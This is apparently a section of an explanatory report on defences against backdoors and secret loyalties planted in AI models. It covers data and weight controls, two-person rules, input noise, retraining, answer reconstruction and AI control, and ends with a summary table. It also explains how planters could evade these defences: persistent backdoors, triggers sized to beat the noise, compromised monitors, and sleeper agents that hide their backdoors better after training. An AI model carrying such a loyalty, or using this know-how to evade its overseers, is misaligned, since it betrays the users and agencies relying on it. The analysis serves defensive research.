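Pistillo and his co-authors, who work at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, propose that the US government extend its insider-risk programmes to AI models. These programmes are meant to catch employees and contractors who misuse their access, so "insider" here means someone inside the agency that uses the model, not at the developer. The official definition requires authorised access and actions that harm national security, even unwittingly. Models increasingly meet the first requirement, since some now run on classified networks. But most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover software.

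Pistillo and colleagues propose that agencies test a model in the setting where they will use it, monitor it continuously, block harmful actions and keep strengthening the controls. An agency would decide in advance what behaviour disqualifies a model, and revoke the model's access if that behaviour appears. It would also keep checking the model's reliability after purchase.

The proposal concerns models that are misaligned by accident, but it also suits planted loyalties, because the agency can withdraw access without establishing who caused the behaviour. It also doesn't rely on a test passed before purchase. However, months of good behaviour prove little about a model with a secret trigger. Insider-threat programmes for people have the same weakness. One of the paper's examples is Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official with access to counterintelligence secrets, who hid what he was doing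 for decades.

Investigators who vet a member of staff can study decades of records that the person didn't write, but most of the evidence about a model's past belongs to its developer. Unlike a disloyal official, who is one person, a model may have thousands of copies doing different jobs in the same agency. If one copy fails, the agency has to suspect them all, and may find it can't work without them.

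### Evidence about the maker

A supplier could fairly object to being treated as guilty. The theorems prove that tests can't certify certain models, but that isn't evidence that any particular model contains a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor, though the size of that risk depends on the party.

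The 10% in the bank's calculation is far too high for most suppliers. If the bank's initial suspicion of a supplier is only 0.1%, a flag from the test with an advantage of 0.12 raises it to about 0.3%. The starting figure therefore matters more than the test, and the buyer gets it from ordinary evidence about the maker, such as its record, its owners, the laws that govern it and what it would lose if it were exposed. The Atlantic Council (2025) recommends "know your supplier" practices for this purpose, in which an organisation checks the security of every other company in its AI supply chain.

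Such evidence can easily outweigh a technical test. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of honest suppliers would let an inspector examine their training records, but only 45% of dishonest ones would. Snoogle's agreement would lower the bank's suspicion from 10% to about 5%, a bigger drop than the bank would get from a pass on a test with an advantage of 0.12. A refusal would raise its suspicion to 38%. This evidence becomes weaker if dishonest suppliers learn to forge the records.

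Reputation and liability deter a supplier only to the extent that it expects to be caught, and an undetectable backdoor lowers that expectation. The supplier still runs some risk, because a leak can expose a backdoor that an audit would miss. *AI Integrity* accepts that companies have reputational reasons to prevent tampering but doubts that market incentives alone will fund the necessary research and engineering. A contract can make the supplier pay for losses once a backdoor is discovered. That might satisfy a bank left with bad loans, but it would be of little use to a state that had lost control of its army.

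These incentives also apply to the company, but the planter may be someone inside it. An executive who would lose a lot in a scandal may sincerely tell the bank that the model is clean, and may know no more about it than the bank does.

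## Which defences work without finding the backdoor?

A planter needs to control some part of how a model is made, and the backdoor or loyalty must then keep working. A defender can remove either condition without knowing whether anything was planted. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

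### Who draws the random numbers

The Fourier and ReLU backdoors of 2022 and the deep-network backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues all require the planter to draw the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues listed three ways to prevent this in 2022.

The simplest is for the client to draw the numbers and hand them to the trainer along with the data.

Alternatively, the trainer can draw the random numbers and prove that it drew them properly. The proof has to cover how the trainer got the numbers, because Gaussian pancakes, which hide a secret pattern, pass every efficient test of the numbers themselves. For example, the trainer and the client could agree on a public program that turns next week's lottery result into a long list of random-looking numbers, which anyone could recalculate. The client would have to trust that program, since a planter who wrote it could build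 the secret pattern into it.

Several servers can also generate the numbers together, using a kind of coin-flipping protocol that dates from 1981. Each server picks a random string of bits and commits to it without revealing it. The servers reveal their strings only after all of them have committed. They then combine the strings bit by bit, writing 1 where the number of ones is odd and 0 where it is even. If a dishonest server contributes 0110 and an honest one contributes 1011, the result is 1101. The dishonest server had to choose its string before it saw the honest one, so the result is as random as the honest string. One honest server is enough, provided no server can back out after seeing the others' strings.

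A trainer could still ignore the numbers, so the client also needs a proof of correct training. This is a cryptographic certificate that lets the client check, with little work, that the trainer ran a specified program on specified inputs and got the delivered weights. It would also expose a signature checker added after training. Producing the certificate takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself, though Goldwasser and colleagues hope the technology will mature.

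None of this helps much if the client is also buying expertise. If the bank leaves the design, data and procedure to Snoogle, the certificate shows only that Snoogle followed its own plan.

An AI company is better placed because it can treat its own engineers as the untrusted trainer. It knows the training recipe and could have a separate team generate the random numbers. That would stop a lone engineer from planting a Fourier-type backdoor, but not from tampering with the data, which is the more likely attack.

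### Davidson's three plans

Davidson's Forethought note of January 2026 sorts AI companies by how well they protect their data and finished weights. Under Plan A, a company audits the trained model, prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for one with different weights or a different prompt, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data. Plan B leaves out the data record. Under Plan C, the company only audits the model.

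Each plan depends on a different assumption. Plan C works only if the model people use is the one that passed the audit. Plan B doesn't need that assumption, but it needs auditors who can find a secret loyalty in a finished model, which they have mostly failed to do without the training data. Plan A gives them the data, but it assumes that nobody can train on unrecorded data and that someone can recognise poisoned data in the record.

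*AI Integrity* describes what a trustworthy record of training data would involve. The company would use storage that prevents items from being altered once written, and would require several people to approve any change to a dataset. It would log every filter applied, the source and date of each web page, and which model wrote each synthetic example. Recording which model wrote each example matters because a model can pass traits to a closely related model through text that looks harmless. Davidson suggests extra caution with data that someone generates midway through training, when they may have access to the model they want to influence.

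A complete record still doesn't show which entries are poisoned. *AI Integrity* estimates how much poisoned text an attacker would need to get past a hypothetical filter that catches 99.9% of it. The estimate starts from the finding that 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens (word fragments), can backdoor a model. With the filter in place, the attacker would need to supply about 287 million tokens, which is 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. This assumes that larger models don't take more documents to backdoor, but the experiment behind the 250-document finding covered only models much smaller than today's largest.

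The record may be more useful once investigators suspect a particular principal, because they can then search the data for text that favours it. *AI Integrity* considers this easier than looking for poison in general. The monitoring in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found poisoned examples without such a clue, but the datasets were small and the poison was undisguised.

To prevent anyone from swapping the audited model for another, the company can compute a hash of the audited weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight. The servers that run the model then regularly hash the weights they are running and compare the result with the original hash. *AI Integrity* says hardware should ideally enforce this check. The system prompt needs the same protection, because a planter could put a password there.

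Hashes are much less useful during training, because the weights are supposed to change at every step and there is no correct hash to compare them with. The company could save the weights, data and random seeds at each step, but a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so the weights alone would fill about 200,000 terabytes over 100,000 steps. An auditor who reran the training and got different weights couldn't tell tampering from ordinary variation, because large training runs don't normally give exactly the same result twice.

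Davidson suspected in January that frontier companies were on Plan C. He gave no evidence from inside the companies, and security arrangements can change within months. The public evidence fits his guess. An unauthorised change to Grok's prompt got past xAI's review in May 2025, and *AI Integrity* judged in 2026 that infrastructure security and data auditing were significantly underdeveloped. A company could prove him wrong by letting an outsider compare the hashes of the audited model and the model its customers use.

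If Davidson is right, better auditing tools won't help, and he calls this purely a problem of information security. He would put 40% of additional research effort into Plan A, 55% into Plan B and only about 5% into Plan C, mostly to build alarming demonstrations to press companies to improve. He thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI will have sped up the engineering. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, he expects them to be on Plan B, which he doubts will be enough.

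### Rules that bind the chief executive

Most of these protections depend on the rules about who can switch them off. *AI Integrity* recommends that several people approve any change to the training data, the data filters or the deployed model. Someone independent should then confirm that the deployed model matches the approved copy, and a log should record who approved it, what tests they ran and how the model is meant to behave.

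Under a two-person rule, an engineer who wants to plant a secret loyalty, including one working for a state, has to recruit a colleague or deceive one, for example with a document that looks routine. Deception may be easy if the colleague approves dozens of changes a day without reading them.

An executive can override a rule that requires a second approver, or satisfy it on paper by choosing an obedient one. Kwon and colleagues want companies to apply strict access rules to executives as well as staff. The rule would bind a chief executive only if the second approver were someone the executive can't dismiss, such as a person appointed by the board. Nobody should be able to override the rule alone, and the log should be stored where the executive can't delete it.

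A log doesn't prevent anything by itself, but it preserves evidence that a planter would want to destroy. It also helps an employee who receives a suspicious order from an executive, because a board member or regulator can check the claim instead of weighing the employee's word against the executive's. The employee still needs a way to report outside the chain of command and protection against dismissal, or the people best placed to expose an executive will have good reason to keep quiet.

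Rules against junior insiders can increase the risk from executives. *AI Integrity* suggests splitting the work on data filters between teams, so that no ordinary employee knows enough of the system to design poison that gets through it. It concedes that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who see everything. If those people report to the chief executive, the company has protected itself from its engineers by becoming more dependent on its leadership. Canary tests have less of this drawback. Staff insert known malicious samples and check that the filters catch them, which can reveal sabotage of a filter even if nobody finds any real poison.

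*AI Integrity* proposes voluntary government standards with three levels of protection. The lowest is meant to stop disgruntled employees and criminal groups with up to $1 million and about ten skilled people. The highest is meant to stop a state that can spend close to $1 billion and assign 1,000 people for several years, and it requires research that nobody has yet done. A chief executive doesn't fit on this scale, because their advantage is authority rather than money or staff.

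Companies' promises so far address only parts of the problem. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about threats, though *AI Integrity* notes that the arrangement lacks government participation and legal protection for sensitive disclosures. The agreement may help one company warn another about a new kind of poisoning, but it doesn't restrict who may alter a company's own model. xAI has promised to publish its system prompts, which lets outsiders look for planted instructions in the prompts but not in the weights.

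A pledge to strengthen internal controls or admit outside evaluators protects against a planted loyalty only if outsiders can see the training records, confirm which model is running and report to someone other than the executive they may have to accuse. *AI Integrity* also proposes exercises in which government teams and security firms attack AI companies' systems. Participation would be voluntary at first, but by the third year it could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

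### Adding noise to the input

Suppose these protections fail, or the bank has no say in them, and it still wants to use a model that may contain a backdoor. If Snoogle's triggers are small changes to a form, the bank can blur those changes.

For each application, the bank makes many copies with random changes to the numbers, runs the model on all of them and averages the answers. If it changes the requested amount by up to 500 in either direction, the copies of an application for 20,000 range from 19,500 to 20,500, and those of one for 20,013 range from 19,513 to 20,513. The two ranges overlap by 98.7%, so the share of yes answers can differ by at most 1.3 percentage points, however maliciously Snoogle designed the model. The trick with the last two digits could change the decision only for someone already on the borderline.

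This protection requires no assumptions about the model, but to keep the model accurate the bank must assume that the right decision seldom depends on small differences between applications. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions of this kind, the averaged model is nearly as accurate as the original, and that the loss of accuracy grows with the amount of noise. The bank can also measure this loss on its own test data.

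The bank has to guess how large the triggers are. A planter who knows how much noise the bank adds can design a backdoor with larger triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues say that a variant of their signature backdoor would survive noise much smaller than its triggers. If the triggers were large enough, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would make the model useless.

The 2024 paper on removal identifies a different weakness, which is that a planter may not use small changes at all. In its example, a tax authority buys a model that screens returns for fraud, and the supplier has secretly arranged for favoured people to pass. The supplier can corrupt the model's answers for every return that resembles a favoured person's. All the noisy copies of such a return then get the corrupted answer too, so averaging has no effect. Such returns are so rare that the model's overall accuracy hardly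 changes.

### Training the backdoor away

The bank could also train the model further on clean examples to try to disrupt any backdoor Snoogle planted. This can fail completely, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a planter can rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The rebuilt network gives the same answers, with only one extra layer and a similar overall size. Gradient descent calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly while the others stayed put. The rebuilt network corrects errors in its own weights, so moving any single weight has no effect on the answer. Every calculated adjustment is therefore zero, however long the training continues and whatever its objective.

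The signature backdoor usually has this persistence without special effort. The 2022 paper left open how far a planter could make the Fourier and ReLU backdoors persist in the same way. The theorem covers only gradient descent, so it doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive if the buyer changes many weights at once in some other way.

Results on more ordinary networks are mixed. Choudhary and colleagues trained their backdoored image classifiers for 20 more rounds on clean samples of roughly 400 to 700 images. The table shows the share of triggered images that the network put in the planter's chosen class. Any alteration to an image causes some mistakes, so the last column shows how often the same trigger worked on a network without a backdoor.

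| Images | Network | Before further training | After further training | Network without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | ConvNet | 99.5% | Above 99% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 99.6% | Above 99% | 18.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ConvNet | 75.5% | 71.1% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
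| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 95.5% | 63.6% | 0.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | ConvNet | 75.0% | 4.9% | 11.6% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% | 2.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 70.8% | 56.2% | 1.2% |

Further training brought the trigger's success rate close to or below its natural rate in only two of the nine cases. The researchers had an advantage over a buyer because they retrained exactly the layers they had altered, and a buyer wouldn't know which layers those were. But a buyer with more clean images might do better. A buyer who doesn't have the trigger can't measure how well the retraining worked.

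Davidson proposes a way to get some evidence about whether training has removed an unknown password from a language model. The defenders plant ten passwords of their own, train the model until none of them works, and hope that this has removed the unknown one too. Alternatively, they could train in a master password that overrides all the others and include it in every prompt. Nobody knows whether either method would work if someone else had planted the password in a different way. Success with the ten known passwords might also be misleading, because training against bad behaviour made some of the sleeper agents better at hiding their backdoors.

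### Rebuilding the answer from ordinary inputs

The strongest guarantees come from an older idea in computer science, which is to work out the answer you need from a suspect program's answers to randomised questions. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers to a random 15% of sums, and you need 38 + 45. You pick a random number, such as 17, and ask for 38 + 17, then 45 − 17, then the sum of the two results. The correct answers are 55, 28 and 83, and you never have to ask for 38 + 45 directly. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, so if you repeat this with many random numbers and take the most common final answer, you will almost certainly be right, even if 38 + 45 is one of the corrupted sums.

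Goldwasser and colleagues apply this in their 2024 paper to models whose correct answers follow a simple rule. Suppose a model predicts the bank's loss on a loan, and the true loss is close to a linear function, a weighted sum of the numbers on the form. To evaluate a suspicious application, the bank runs the model on two other applications that lie on a straight line with it. The bank chooses them at random so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary application. Snoogle can't have corrupted the model's answers on many ordinary applications without spoiling its accuracy, so both answers are probably uncorrupted. If the model predicts a loss of 12 at distance 4 from the suspicious application and 15 at distance 6, the line through those points gives 6 at the application itself. The bank repeats this several times and takes the median.

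Longer forms don't require more questions, and the bank needs no new examples with known answers. But extending the line magnifies any errors in the two answers. To guarantee a result within 1,000 dollars on a form with 100 numbers, the basic version needs a model that is already accurate to within 50 cents on nearly all ordinary applications. Snoogle can also still push the result up or down within that margin. A refined version reduces the growth in errors and rules out a systematic push, if the noise in the true answers is harmless. The proof also assumes that applications are spread evenly over the range of possible forms, which real ones are not.

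A second method builds an entire clean model when the forms consist of yes-or-no boxes. Any rule for deciding such forms can be written as a weighted sum of patterns, each of which records whether the number of ticked boxes in some group is odd or even. The method works if the correct rule is close to one whose nonzero weights are all large, as when the decision depends on only a few boxes. A backdoor that affects only rare forms barely changes these weights, so a standard algorithm can find all the important patterns by querying Snoogle's model. The bank then measures each pattern's weight on its own data and builds a new model from the results. Because the bank uses Snoogle's model only to find the patterns, the new model is practically the same whether or not Snoogle's had a backdoor.

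Both methods must start from an accurate model, and the bank can check the accuracy with a modest random sample. The correct answers must also be simple in the required way. The bank usually has to assume this, but Snoogle can't change whether it is true, because it depends on the borrowers and not the model. That is also why the methods work even if the planter chooses the trigger, whereas the defender in ARC's game needed a random one. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work for every type of data. The simplest rules are also the easiest for a bank to learn for itself, so removal is worthwhile only where it costs less than training a new model.

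### What is left against a broad loyalty

In a simple classifier, the removal methods would work on favouritism as well as backdoors. If Snoogle's model approved Snoogle's friends without any trigger, each wrongful approval would count as an error, and the guarantee would hold as long as the total error stayed within the limit. The guarantees don't extend to a language model that writes, advises and acts. A lending policy, for example, has no single correct draft, and the best draft isn't close to a weighted sum of the words in the request.

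The other treatments only partly carry over. A bank could have a separate program reword every prompt, much as it adds noise to numbers, and this might destroy a password hidden in deliberate typos. It wouldn't affect a model that uses the prompt's meaning to recognise an opportunity to help its principal. Training with dummy passwords is also aimed at passwords. Further training on honest examples might weaken a broad loyalty, but nobody has shown that it would, and if the model already behaves well on those examples, there is little for the training to correct.

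The controls on data, weights and people are more useful here, because they work the same way whether the planter wants a fixed trigger or a model that schemes. But they have to be in place before the planting. If a company introduced them after a secretly loyal model had begun helping to train its successors, they would protect the loyalty too.

After that, a defender can only limit what the model can do. *AI Integrity* calls this AI control, and compares it to computer networks that keep checking users after they log in. An agency gives the model narrow tasks, runs it in an isolated environment, monitors its reasoning and actions, and requires models from other developers to agree before it does anything drastic. Davidson points out that if the model has a password loyalty, defenders can trust its work whenever they know the password is absent, and might use it then to help with the monitoring.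 If the loyalty is always active, there is no time when they can safely do this. An insider could also compromise the monitors, so Kwon and colleagues want them to come from an independent source.

Control works best against a model that must do something conspicuous to help its principal, such as copying itself or taking over a weapon. It works less well against a model that gives advice. A model that is allowed to recommend suppliers can favour its principal without leaving its assigned task, and a model that a general relies on for strategy already has the access it needs.

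| Defence | Power it removes | Planter it stops | Planter it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers from the client, from several servers or with a proof | Choosing the random numbers | An engineer or training service that otherwise follows the agreed procedure | A trainer who also designs the procedure; anyone who alters data or weights |
| Proof of correct training | Departing from the agreed procedure or editing the result | A training service working to the client's full specification | A supplier of expertise; a data supplier |
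| Tamper-proof data records | Training on data that nobody has logged | An engineer who slips in extra examples | An outsider whose poison looks harmless; an executive who controls the records |
| Hash checks on the deployed model and prompt | Exchanging the model after the audit | An insider who substitutes a loyal model | Anyone whose loyalty was already in the audited model |
| Two-person approval | Acting alone | A single engineer | An executive who picks the approvers; a state with two insiders |
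| Logs outside the executive's control, with protected reporting | Destroying evidence and silencing witnesses | An executive who needs human help and fears exposure | An executive whose AI systems do the work and whose logs nobody reads |
| Noise added to inputs | Using small triggers | A supplier whose triggers are smaller than the noise | A supplier who plans for the noise; the planter of a broad loyalty |
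| Further training | Keeping planted weights intact | Some suppliers who edit a trained model | A supplier who makes the backdoor persistent |
| Rebuilding answers from ordinary inputs | Deciding the answers to rare inputs | Any supplier of an accurate model for a sufficiently simple task | The supplier of a language model |
| Limits and monitoring during use | Letting the model act freely | A planter who needs the model to do something conspicuous | A planter who needs only slanted advice; an insider who controls the monitors |
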